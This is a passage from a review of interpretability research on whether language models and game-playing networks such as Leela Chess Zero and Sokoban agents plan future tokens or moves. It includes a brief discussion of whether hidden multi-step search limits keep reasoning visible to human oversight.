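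*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), however, found little evidence of an early answer on such questions when it tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MMLU-Redux, a revised version of MMLU. A quarter of the way through the reasoning, a probe identified the model's final choice in 29.4% of cases, compared with 26.7% for always guessing the most common letter. It reached 91.5% only at the end. These figures exclude the 330 of 1,000 questions that the model didn't finish within the token limit, which may well have been harder.

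They also tested the probe at the token just before the model first mentioned an option that it would later reject. There the probe picked out the option about to be mentioned 79% of the time and the final choice 30% of the time. A probe trained to predict the final answer may therefore largely be detecting what the model is about to write. Near the end of the reasoning, the model is about to write its final answer, so high accuracy there is weak evidence of a plan made far in advance.

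*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) reports that on several hard benchmarks, about 32% to 67% of the reasoning tokens came after the last change in the model's predicted answer. This share is not a planning horizon, so it need not contradict the short horizon that the WeChat team found. A model can work out an answer in writing and then spend a long time checking it. In one of the WeChat team's examples, Qwen3-32B counts nine sevens, concludes that the number is odd, and then counts them all again. The answer is settled well before the end, but the model reached it by counting the sevens in its written reasoning.

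### Plans that change as the model writes

These studies treat a short horizon as a limit on what models plan. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, propose that a model may plan a whole sequence and then replace the plan. They describe the choice of a planned response s to a prompt I with Bayes' rule:

P(s | I) ∝ P(I | s) · P(s)

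P(s) is the model's general preference for certain responses, and P(I | s) measures how well a response fits the prompt. Human writing differs from model-generated text, so the model's estimate of fit is uncertain at first, and its general preferences dominate. As its own text fills the context, this uncertainty shrinks and the plan shifts towards responses that fit the prompt. An early hidden state would then predict later text poorly because the plan has changed.

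In the first experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct each wrote 69 sequences of 60 guesses at the heights of random British adults. Each sequence began with a different number, and the models always chose the highest-scoring token. The researchers fitted regressions from the hidden states to later numbers, up to 172 tokens ahead. The fit got much worse with distance. But at a fixed distance of eight tokens, or three numbers, the fit improved over the course of the sequence. The share of variance explained rose to almost 0.8 for Llama and close to 1 for Qwen.

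Yan and colleagues take this as a sign that the plan stabilizes, but repetition is at least as plausible an explanation. Models that always choose the highest-scoring token often fall into loops, and a number in a loop is easy to predict from the ones before it. The prompt asked for random guesses, but the model's guesses may not have been random. The regressions may also overfit, because each one for the eight-token test had 69 sequences and more than 3,500 inputs, and the paper doesn't mention testing them on held-out sequences.

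The second experiment uses only the models' output. The researchers drew 64 numbers from a normal distribution with a mean between −50 and 50 and asked each model to continue the sample. They then gave the model only its own 64 numbers and asked it to continue those. If the account is right, the first new number should be less biased the second time.

For Llama, this was true in some conditions. With a true mean of 10, its first number averaged −1.9 after the real sample and 9.4 after its own. The difference was statistically significant for five of the seven means. The first number moved closer to the true mean in three of these and further away in the other two. For Qwen, none of the seven differences was significant. Llama's improvement could also come from the numbers themselves, since it sometimes overcorrected after a low start, which would raise the values in its second example.

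The idea that plans shift is poorly supported, but if it were right, it would matter for every horizon in this section. A hidden state could contain a complete plan that fails to predict the text only because the model later dropped it. Yan and colleagues say they don't know whether the pattern holds for free text. They also didn't intervene on the models' hidden states, which would be the direct way to test whether a model was ever using an early plan.

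### Changing an early decision

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, did intervene on reasoning models. They first trained a linear probe to predict whether a model would call an external tool, and in some cases the probe could do so before the model had written any reasoning tokens. They then steered the model along the direction that represents this decision. This flipped its behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the model often justified the new decision in its written reasoning instead of resisting it.

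The upper end of that range is good evidence that the early representation affects what the model does, which none of the horizon measurements show. At 7%, the probe may be detecting something that has little effect on the model's behavior. Whether to call a tool is also a much coarser decision than which word to end a line on, and it often follows from the request itself.

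## Training experiments on whether models prepare for later tokens

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) gives two explanations for how a hidden state could come to contain information about later text. In pre-caching, training has taught the model to compute something useful only for later tokens. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the features most useful for the next token happen to be useful for later ones as well.

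The prompt "Madison Square Garden is located in" is probably a case of breadcrumbs. To output "New", the model needs something like a representation of New York, which also predicts "York". The "rabbit" representation at the line break of the carrot couplet looks more like pre-caching, because having a rhyme ready hardly helps the model predict the next word, "His". If breadcrumbs explain most of what probes can read, probing results on ordinary text provide little evidence about planning.

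### Myopic training

Training reduces a model's loss, a penalty that shrinks as the model gives more probability to the correct next token. Each position has its own loss, but attention connects the positions. The prediction at position 9 draws on the hidden states at position 4, so training can reduce the loss at position 9 by changing what the model computes at position 4. Let ℓ_j be the loss at position j, and ∇_i the change to the weights, as used at position i, that affects it. The full learning signal is then:

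Σ_i Σ_{j≥i} ∇_i ℓ_j

The terms with j = i improve each position's own prediction, while the terms with j > i improve later predictions and so encourage pre-caching.

Myopic training removes the terms with j > i. The model still reads earlier hidden states through attention, but training treats them as fixed numbers, so it never adjusts the computation at position 4 to improve the prediction at position 9. Wu and colleagues train one model this way and another normally, and call the difference in loss the myopia gap. A small gap means a model can predict nearly as well with breadcrumbs alone.

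They first checked the method on an artificial task where preparation should matter a great deal. At each position n, a two-layer transformer received a random number x_n and a switch z_n, which was either 0 or 1, and had to output:

y_n = z_n Σ_{i=1}^{10} sin(10x_{n−i}) + (1 − z_n)x_n

The answer is the current number when the switch is off, and a sum of sines of the ten previous numbers when it is on. Computing ten sines at once is hard for such a small network. Computing each sine when its number arrives and adding them up later is much easier, but each sine is useless at the position where it is computed.

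The normally trained models learned to do this. Their loss, adjusted for how often the switch was on, was between 0.003 and 0.096. The myopic models' loss was between 0.97 and 1.26, where 1.26 is the loss from always answering zero. Linear probes also found the sine of the current number after the first layer of the normal models. A linear probe can't compute this sine from the number itself, so the network must have computed it. The model computed the sines even in the most extreme version, where the switch was on at only 1% of positions and about 90% of the sines were never used.

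### GPT-2 and larger models

On ordinary text, the effect was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million web passages of 64 tokens each. The loss was 3.28 with normal training, 3.40 with myopic training, and 5.33 for a version that couldn't use earlier positions. The myopic model therefore got about 94% of the benefit of context, even though its training didn't reward preparing for later tokens.

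A small gap could also mean that the normal model does a lot of pre-caching for little gain. The researchers therefore trained a third GPT-2 that took its past hidden states from the finished normal model and could devote all its own computation to the next token. Its loss was 3.26, only about 0.02 lower than the normal model's, so preparing for later tokens barely worsens GPT-2's next-token predictions. This is weaker evidence that little preparation happens, because a network with spare capacity could store a rhyme word with almost no effect on those predictions.

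The gap is also an average over web text, so it would barely register planning that happens only in verse.

To test larger models, Wu and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open models, in sizes from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The gap grew with model size from 70 million parameters upwards. They conclude that pre-caching is no longer negligible in the larger models, which would fit Hanna and Ameisen's finding that planning grows with scale in the Qwen-3 family.

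The Pythia results are harder to interpret than the GPT-2 result because every Pythia run started from a normally trained checkpoint and continued on 10 million short sequences. The team did this because the larger models needed more training data than it had prepared. The myopic runs therefore had to replace whatever pre-caching the models had already learned, while the normal runs could keep it. Larger models may have more to replace, so relearning could explain some of the growth in the gap between myopic and normal training. Separating this effect from any real increase in pre-caching would require myopic training from scratch at several sizes.

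Experiments on multiplication show more directly what models use pre-caching for. The team trained GPT-2 to multiply numbers padded with zeros. A normal model can use the padding positions for intermediate computation, even though the next token there is another zero. Padding to ten digits instead of five improved the normal model and hurt the myopic one, whose accuracy on pairs of five-digit numbers fell from 39% to 5%. The longer input also makes the relevant digits harder to find, which probably explains why the myopic model got worse instead of staying the same.

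Wu and colleagues tested scale with myopic training, which blocks the signal from every later token in the passage and so involves no chosen distance. Their only probes are in the sine task, where they look for functions of current and past inputs in a two-layer network. Nainani and colleagues are therefore wrong to describe the study as repeating a fixed-distance probe across model scales. The 64-token passages do limit the horizon, but much less than a probe for the token four places ahead would. The complaint about single prompts and narrow domains doesn't fit either, because the text was general.

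A better objection is that the myopia gap doesn't show whether a pre-cached feature is a planned word, a partial product or a summary of the sentence so far.

### Where a feature's learning signal comes from

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) moved from whole models to single features in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, published in March 2026. They divide the learning signal behind a feature at a given position into three parts:

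- The direct part comes from the loss on the immediate next token.
- The pre-cached part comes from the losses on later tokens, which reach the feature through attention.
- The shared part comes from computation that bypasses the feature at this position. A transformer uses the same weights everywhere, so a feature that it learns because it helps at position 9 can also appear at position 4.

Myopic training doesn't block the shared part, so even a myopic model may hold information that is useless for the next token. This makes it harder to decide between pre-caching and breadcrumbs.

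Rofin and colleagues could measure all three parts of the signal in small models. They trained a model, fitted probes for the features of interest, then repeated the training run exactly and recorded how far each part pushed the model towards its final features. One model, which predicted legal moves in the board game Othello, represented squares even when they had no bearing on the next legal move. The pre-cached and shared signals accounted for this, while the direct signal for those squares was indistinguishable from zero.

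They also trained tiny language models on simple children's stories. Myopic training raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, a far larger gap than in GPT-2. The two gaps aren't exactly comparable because the texts and tokenizers differ. The story models also had only four layers and a short training run. Still, such a large gap in such a small model is some evidence against the idea that pre-caching matters mainly at scale. Grammatical features were about as easy to read from the myopic models as from the normal ones, but a feature for how far the story had progressed depended partly on pre-caching.

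Repeating the training of a large model would cost too much, so for Google's Gemma 2 2B the researchers estimated the origin of features from the finished model. They took features from a sparse autoencoder at layer 15, switched each one off at a token where it was most active, and measured how much the model's predictions changed over the next several tokens. Each feature w gets a score:

Q(w) = (total change in predictions after the next token) / (change in the next-token prediction)

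The higher a feature's score, the more it affects later predictions relative to the next one. Rofin and colleagues show that, near the finished model, this ratio approximates the ratio of pre-cached to direct signal. Among the 14,565 features with a noticeable effect, scores ranged from 0.002 to more than 13,000. The features at both extremes tended to concern code or the formal structure of text. The highest-scoring feature was one for class and method definitions in programs.

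They then tested whether the high-scoring features are the ones that make later tokens readable. They trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places ahead from Gemma's hidden state, passing each map's output through the model's own decoder. They measured how closely each feature's direction aligned with the directions the maps relied on. The correlation between this alignment and Q was negative at every distance, so pre-cached features contributed less to look-ahead than direct ones.

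This favours breadcrumbs, at least for the probing results. The maps relied more on features that act on the next token than on features that act mainly on later tokens, as one would expect if "New" and "York" come from the same representation. If deliberate preparation made later tokens readable, one would expect the reverse.

Rofin and colleagues go too far in calling the result strong evidence that look-ahead doesn't come from implicit planning. Like the myopia gap, the maps reflect an average over ordinary text, so they would miss planning confined to verse. They are also linear and read exact tokens at preset distances, so Nainani and colleagues' objection to fixed horizons applies to this part of the study. And the score describes the finished model, so it may not reflect how a feature emerged during training.

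A planned rhyme should get a high score. Switching off the "rabbit" feature at the line break would hardly change the prediction of "His" but could change the end of the line, provided the end fell within the measured window. The study shows that features with mostly delayed effects exist in Gemma, and that they aren't the main reason linear maps can read later tokens. The researchers didn't test whether any of these features represents a word the model is writing towards.

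### Why next-token training may fail to teach planning

In the sine task, the later predictions were nearly impossible without preparation, so training rewarded preparation. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) describes the opposite situation, in which the later tokens are easy to predict from the earlier ones. Training on those later tokens then does not reward preparation, even though their learning signal can reach the earlier positions.

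Their example is the star graph. Suppose node 7 is the centre, with two branches:

- 7 → 3 → 9 → 5
- 7 → 8 → 2 → 6

The model gets the six links in random order, plus the start (7) and the goal (6), and has to write the path 7, 8, 2, 6. It has to choose 8 over 3 before writing its first step. It can do this by working back from the goal, finding that 6 follows 2 and 2 follows 8, or by following both branches outwards to find which one reaches 6.

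During training, however, the model sees the correct earlier tokens when it predicts each new one, a procedure called teacher forcing. Given 7 and 8, it can predict 2 using only the link that begins with 8, and it can then predict 6 using only the link that begins with 2. Neither prediction requires looking ahead. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's cues.

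Once the model has learned the shortcut, only the choice between 3 and 8 still provides a training signal for learning to search. If any look-up in the chain is wrong, the answer is no better than a guess, so training does not reinforce a partly correct search. If each step had ten possible operations, three steps would allow 1,000 combinations and five steps 100,000, with only one correct combination in each case. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the time needed to learn from this signal grows exponentially with the number of steps.

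The researchers trained a small transformer, a pretrained GPT-2 Large and Mamba, which has a different architecture, on up to 200,000 graphs per graph shape. All three fitted the training graphs, but on new graphs of the same shape their accuracy was about 1/d, where d is the number of branches. A model that picked a branch at random and followed it would do as well. When the researchers gave the models a random first step, the models nearly always followed that branch to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) reports that the failure occurred even on graphs with two branches and a path length of five.

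Two changes to the training support this explanation. The first had the models write the path backwards from the goal, and they learned the task because every step was then a simple look-up. The second replaced the correct earlier tokens with identical dummy tokens, which made the shortcut impossible. This worked on some of the easier graphs, and GPT-2 Large learned the nodes nearest the goal first. In most cases, though, the models couldn't even fit the training data, so removing the shortcut helps but doesn't make the search easy to learn.

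Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that the same thing happens with stories, where a writer may have to settle the backstory before writing the conflict that it later resolves. They didn't test this. In ordinary text, a model that has only a vague idea of how a sentence will end can still predict the words in between slightly better, as with "rabbit" and "starving", and training rewards even this small improvement. The star graph task gives no such partial credit. The result shows that next-token training can fail to teach look-ahead, but not how often this happens in language.

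### How many steps models can discover

In *The Depth Ceiling*, published in April 2026, Xu and colleagues measured how deep a search a model can learn from the remaining signal. Their models output only the first node after the centre, so the training answers don't reveal any later nodes. They trained a separate model for each combination of depth and number of branches, so that no model could learn short searches first and extend them.

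Depth here is the number of links from the centre to the goal, which is three in the example above. The team left out depth two because the answer there is the goal's only neighbour. A similar look-up may explain the mutual-information results on path-finding, but it isn't enough for the deeper star graphs.

A model counts as having reached a depth if it does detectably better than guessing for at least one of five branch numbers, from two to ten. The results were:

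| Model | Training examples per configuration | Greatest depth reached (graph steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 1.6 million parameters | 100,000 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10,000 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2,000 | 4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10,000 | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,000 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | None (worked examples in the prompt) | 7 |

The small transformer almost perfectly solved graphs of depth three with up to five branches. It failed at depth four, and giving it more layers, more attention heads or longer vectors didn't help. The graphs on which Bachmann and Nagarajan reported complete failure were at least four links deep, so the two results disagree only slightly, though Xu and colleagues present theirs as a contradiction.

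Scaling from 1.6 million parameters to GPT-4o added only two steps of depth. Scale helped more with breadth, since the small transformer failed with ten branches and all the fine-tuned language models could handle them at depth three. GPT-5.4 reached only depth five without worked examples. OpenAI doesn't offer fine-tuning for this model, so Xu and colleagues treat depth seven as a lower limit on what it could discover through training.

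However, the table isn't a clean test of scale, because the larger models got far fewer training examples, GPT-4o only 100. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that more data might have taken these models further, but think it unlikely that data alone would remove the limit. The failures are also irregular. At depth five, Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect with four or five branches and no better than chance with two, three or ten. At depth four, Qwen3-8B failed only with two branches, which should be the easiest case. Random variation between training runs seems to partly determine whether a model learns the search at all, so the exact ceilings deserve less weight than the general pattern.

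Models could carry out deeper searches than they could learn from direct training at those depths. Language models trained directly on graphs of depth six, seven or eight never did better than chance, but the best models trained only at depth five solved some graphs of up to depth eight. When Qwen2.5-7B failed on graphs deeper than those it had trained on, 95% of its wrong answers were nodes on the correct branch, so it had apparently traced the path back from the goal but stopped too early.

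The task is also easy for a model that is allowed to write out its work. Models trained to trace the path backwards in a written chain of thought solved graphs of depth 20 after only 20 training updates. Xu and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is discovering the search from right and wrong final answers. They see this as encouraging for oversight, because a model that can't discover long hidden searches has to write its reasoning down, where people can check it.

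That reassurance depends on how developers train their models. Xu and colleagues report that Saparov and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on a mixture of shallow and deep problems, and that these models searched at least 15 steps ahead almost perfectly within one forward pass. Real training data also contains problems of many depths, so a limit measured with one depth at a time may underestimate what a model can learn to do without writing out intermediate steps.

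## Look-ahead in chess, Sokoban and block-stacking

Training on problems of many depths seems to help a network learn a hidden search, and games naturally provide that mixture because some positions take one move to win and others take many. Games also have fixed rules, a fully visible state and often a known best move, so researchers can check a suspected plan against the right answer. Nainani and colleagues' complaint about narrow domains applies to every study of this kind, though their complaint about fixed horizons applies only to some.

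### A chess network without search

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. Jenner and colleagues studied the network without the search. It is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, about the size of the smallest GPT-2. Each of the 64 squares has its own hidden state, and attention runs between squares in both directions. A slightly smaller version, also without search, has reached a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess, far better than most amateurs.

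The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best line for both players. To remove puzzles that simple pattern recognition could solve, they discarded any in which a much smaller network gave one of the winning side's moves more than 10% probability. They then kept only puzzles in which Leela gave each of the winning side's moves at least 50% and the small network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the line was close to forced. This left 22,500 puzzles. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece. This happens in 47% of the original collection, so the results describe an unusual kind of position.

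For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues made a slightly altered board, for example with an extra pawn, on which the winning move no longer worked. They chose alterations that barely affected the small network, then patched Leela's hidden states one square at a time. Patching the square where the third move lands (the player's own next move, after the opponent's reply) in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

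L12H12, one of the 24 attention heads in Leela's twelfth layer, often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. The head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each ordered pair of squares. Zeroing only the weight that links these two squares lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the other 4,095 together. But on puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares, zeroing the others had the larger effect, so the head's role depends on the position.

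The best evidence that the third move's landing square matters because of the future move, rather than its current role as, say, an escape square for the king, comes from heads whose attention follows the legal moves of one type of piece. Jenner and colleagues found 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move puts a rook on h4, the network could use rook heads to compute what the rook would attack from there. Blocking the information that flows out of the landing square through the heads for the type of piece that lands there lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The square's current importance doesn't easily explain why rook heads in particular matter, since the rook isn't on h4 yet.

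The team also trained a probe to predict where the third move lands. It takes the hidden state h at the first move's landing square t₁ and compares it with the hidden state at every candidate square y:

Pr(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax_y[(U h_y) · (V h_{t₁}) + c]

U and V are learned tables of weights, and c is a learned offset. Using activations after layer 12, the probe was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights. The score can be this high only because the puzzles have a nearly forced best line and Leela finds it.

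These experiments are closer to a test of backward planning than of forward planning. Leela's representation of a later move affects its choice of an earlier one, much as "rabbit" might affect "starving". But the version of Leela tested here carries nothing over between turns. After the opponent replies, it computes everything again from the new board, so its early representation of the third move can't cause it to play that move later.

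### Further ahead, and more than one line

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) applied the same methods to the fifth and seventh moves. The effects depended heavily on which moves landed on the same square. Patching the fifth move's landing square had a strong effect when the third and fourth moves landed on the same square and the fifth landed elsewhere, but almost no effect when the fourth and fifth landed on the same square. The third move shows the same pattern relative to the moves before it, which suggests that Leela reuses one mechanism at different distances.

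For the seventh move, the patching effects were small, and the probe did only slightly better than on a random network. Cruz's abstract accurately reports information about positions up to seven moves ahead, but the evidence that Leela makes much use of this information is much stronger for the fifth move than for the seventh.

The probe also identified the opponent's moves with high accuracy, but patching the squares of those moves had no significant direct effect when they differed from the squares of the player's moves. Cruz suggests that the network uses this information indirectly. Hanna and Ameisen's animal stories gave a similar result.

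Jenner and colleagues had tested only a single line of play. To see whether Leela compares alternative lines, Cruz looked for puzzles in which it assigned at least 30% probability to each of two first moves, with a clear continuation after both. About 600 of more than 4 million puzzles met all the conditions. Patching the third move's square in one line often raised the probability of the first move in the other line, which is expected if the network compares where the two lines lead. The groups of puzzles contained only 36 to 111 examples and the effects were modest, so I consider this evidence suggestive.

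Cruz also concedes that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

The criticism that the horizon was fixed is correct for Jenner and colleagues, who decided in advance to look at the third move. Cruz also chose the distances in advance, but tested three of them on the same network, which gives a rough idea of where the look-ahead fades. The choice of puzzles seems a more serious limit, because both studies focused on positions where look-ahead was especially likely.

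### When the network finds the right move and plays another

Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solves, so they also left open what happens to look-ahead when Leela fails. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied "forgotten puzzles", where the winning move was Leela's first choice in some middle layer but not in the final output. They found these puzzles with a version of the logit lens. With filters like those of the original study, they collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones, so forgetting isn't rare.

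They then repeated the three earlier tests on the forgotten puzzles. Patching again singled out the third move's landing square, and L12H12 again carried information back from it. The probe was 79% accurate, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. The look-ahead still worked and raised the probability of the correct move, but it no longer determined which move ranked first.

About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases Leela replaced the solution with a quiet move. The researchers also found that the late layers increasingly favour safe positions. When they steered layer 13 to put less weight on the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, and its solve rate on a general set of 10,000 puzzles rose from 88.6% to 92.4%.

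Sandmann and colleagues take this as causal evidence that a learned preference for safety overrides the solution. They're probably right, but the steering result is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Winning moves in puzzles are often aggressive, so pushing a network towards aggression should help even where it had never found the answer. The same steering solved 34% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before.

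Leela is trained to match the results of a search through future moves. In a further test on the forgotten puzzles, that search put an average of 93% of its weight on the correct move, so the training objective isn't the cause. The network had apparently learned a preference that works in ordinary games and applied it to puzzles where it fails.

A bad final answer is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't looked ahead. A causal effect on the probability of an output can also be real without determining which output the model produces.

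### Sokoban agents that build a route

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that learned the game by reinforcement learning, without a built-in model of how moves change the board. The agent's network has three layers and runs through them three times before every action. Each board square has its own set of numbers in every layer, and unlike the chess network, the agent keeps these numbers from one action to the next.

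The team trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. The possible answers are up, down, left, right and never. A probe that read only the 32 numbers for one square did far better than a probe that read the board itself, so the agent, not the probe, had computed the route.

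The criticism of fixed horizons doesn't apply to this study, because the labels cover the rest of the level, whether the push is two moves away or thirty. Nor does it fit well with the team's experiments on a second game, Mini PacMan, where the slides for *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* describe the planning as "dynamic-horizon". The criticism of task-specific probes does apply.

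Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board and could watch plans form. Routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at a time, and the agent sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one. These observations are qualitative, but the team also measured what happened when the agent had to wait five steps before acting. The probes' predictions of its later behaviour steadily improved over the 15 extra rounds of computation.

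To test whether the plans matter, the researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long way round, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. Left alone, the agent takes the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and a single direction vector at the start of the long one. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent solved the whole level by the long route. The success rates, in per cent, were:

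| Layer changed | Agent's route | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often and their results varied a lot, so the 56.2% for boxes in the first layer isn't very impressive, but the other results are strong. The researchers specified only how the long route begins, and the agent worked out the rest and followed it over many moves. Few experiments on language models show an effect on such a long sequence of choices.

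### How the Sokoban plan grows

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how such an agent builds its route. The researchers studied a closely related network with 96 channels, each a grid holding one number per board square, and found that 59 of them store parts of the route. A high number in a "right" channel means a box on that square will go right when the agent pushes it. The researchers could therefore read the plan without training a probe.

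The network builds the route in four steps, which overlap in time:

1. When it processes the board, it activates the path channels near boxes and targets.
2. Learned weights extend each activation to the next square, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so routes bend mainly when they have to.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same weights spread these back along the route and erase a dead end.
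4. Where two routes compete for a box, the more active direction suppresses the other.

Several interventions support this account. Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Deleting the connections between the "down" and "right" channels left two competing routes active at once, as expected from the fourth step. After the researchers multiplied the extension weights by 1.4, the agent solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. They found the main mechanisms in four other training runs, but could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels.

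This analysis found that some channels predict moves up to about ten steps ahead, and others predict moves from there to the end of the level. The long-range channels are useful when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, because the network can store the second crossing without disturbing the first.

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues had used probes on the same network and found that the agent often pauses before acting and that its plan changes faster during the pauses. In the newer work, changing the agent's next step through the agent-movement channels worked 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% through the probe for agent movement. The researchers' explanation is that the probes also relied on channels that merely correlate with the plan. Probes on language models could easily have the same problem, and nobody has a list of the right channels to compare them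 with.

### Language models that stack blocks

Men, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking the Future*, studied language models on this kind of task. In Blocksworld, the model gets the current and goal arrangements of coloured blocks and must list the moves that turn one into the other. Picking up a block and putting it down count as separate steps. The team fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7B, two open models of about 7 billion parameters each, to fill in the missing colours in a plan. On six-step problems with six blocks, the models got the whole plan right 61% and 63% of the time. The analysis uses 400 problems that the models solved.

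First, the researchers measured which parts of the prompt influence the next answer. For each layer, they multiplied every attention weight by the gradient of the loss L with respect to that weight, then added the results over all heads:

I = |Σ_h A_h ⊙ ∂L/∂A_h|

A high score means that a small change in attention between two tokens would noticeably change the loss. The scores, averaged over parts of the prompt, were high for the goal arrangement at every step, and higher for recent steps than for early ones. The method shows where the model gets its information, but not whether that information includes a decision about a later step.

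A linear probe on Llama's hidden states at the first step predicted the sixth answer with an accuracy of 0.51. Accuracy for the sixth answer rose as the model got closer to it, and from the first step, the probe predicted nearer answers more accurately than distant ones. The experiment covers every distance within the six-step plan, which sets its maximum horizon.

Guessing among six colours would give an accuracy of about 0.17, which is too weak a baseline because the prompt describes the goal arrangement and the sixth answer is where the last block goes. A hidden state that encodes only the goal could therefore help a probe predict the last step before the model has planned anything. The reported accuracy is also the best from a set of probes, with about 80 test problems, so it is probably somewhat too high.

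Men and colleagues tried to establish causality by hiding the colours in all previous steps from the model's attention and then revealing one step at a time. In Vicuna, revealing step two raised the probability of the correct sixth answer by 0.24. They conclude that the model isn't greedy, meaning that it considers more than the next step. I don't think this follows. A greedy model also needs the earlier steps to work out where the blocks are now, so hiding them would hurt its performance just as much. A better test would change the suspected representation of step six while leaving the visible history alone, and check whether the sixth answer changes.

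This study is the closest to ordinary language modelling, and its evidence for planning is the weakest. It shows that information about later steps can be read from a fine-tuned model when it succeeds. The researchers call the models' look-ahead preliminary and note that everyday planning, such as describing how to make a meal, often lacks a standard answer to test against.

### What carries over to text

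The chess result shows that a transformer of modest size can represent a later step and use it to choose the next one, within a single forward pass and without an external search program. Leela is a transformer and produces one move at a time, so neither property is enough to rule out planning in language models.

The evidence from games doesn't establish that language models plan, because most of it depends on conditions that ordinary text lacks, such as a board. Leela computes a move's final score from the squares where the piece starts and lands, so researchers had reason to look for future moves on those squares. In Sokoban, five possible labels per square are enough to describe a route. A word that a language model hasn't written yet has no token position, so any plan for it must be stored at an earlier position, which researchers have to find. They also have to guess whether the model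 has stored a word, a sound, a topic or something that no label describes.

The game-playing networks were also trained differently from language models. The Sokoban agents earned rewards for solving levels and received a small penalty for every step. Leela learned to imitate the results of a search, so its training targets already reflected the benefits of looking ahead. Training on text rewards preparation only where it improves the prediction of later tokens, and Wu and colleagues found this benefit to be small for GPT-2. The difference may be smaller for recent reasoning models, which developers also train by reinforcement learning with rewards for correct final answers. Bush and colleagues mention DeepSeek-R1 as one reason to study how such training produces planning, but they did not test a language model.

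Mistakes are also harder to recover from in games. One wrong push can make a Sokoban level unsolvable, but a writer who chooses an awkward word can usually still finish the sentence well. Planning the end of a sentence before starting it is therefore less useful to a language model.

A known best line is the hardest condition to reproduce in language models. Jenner and colleagues could measure how much less likely a patch made the correct move because each puzzle has exactly one. If a patch makes a language model end a story with a fox instead of a bear, both endings may be fine. Researchers can compare the new text with what the model would otherwise have written, but they have no correct answer to judge either against. Rhyming verse has some of the advantages of a game, because rhyme limits the last word of a line to a set that researchers can list in advance.

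## The rhyming study of Claude 3.5 Haiku

In their March 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found a place where the model stores an early choice of rhyming word. They started at the point where the model outputs "rabbit" and traced the word's causes backwards, without deciding beforehand which token to examine or how far ahead to look.

### Tracing "rabbit" to the line break

Anthropic's team used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to approximate the outputs of all the model's MLP layers together. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the approximated output of that layer and every later one.

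With it, the researchers built an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that led to a particular output:

1. They ran the prompt through Claude and recorded how strongly each token position attended to the others.
2. They replaced the MLPs with the transcoder's features. Where the imitation was off, they added an error term, so that the replacement gave exactly the same output as Claude on this prompt.
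3. They held the attention patterns at their recorded values, which let them calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output.
4. They worked back from the output token, dropped features and links with little influence, and grouped similar features by hand.

In the graph for the carrot couplet, features active on "it", at the end of the first line, activate features for words that rhyme with "it". Those activate features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the second line begins. The "rabbit" features then activate other features at the end of the second line that make the model output "rabbit".

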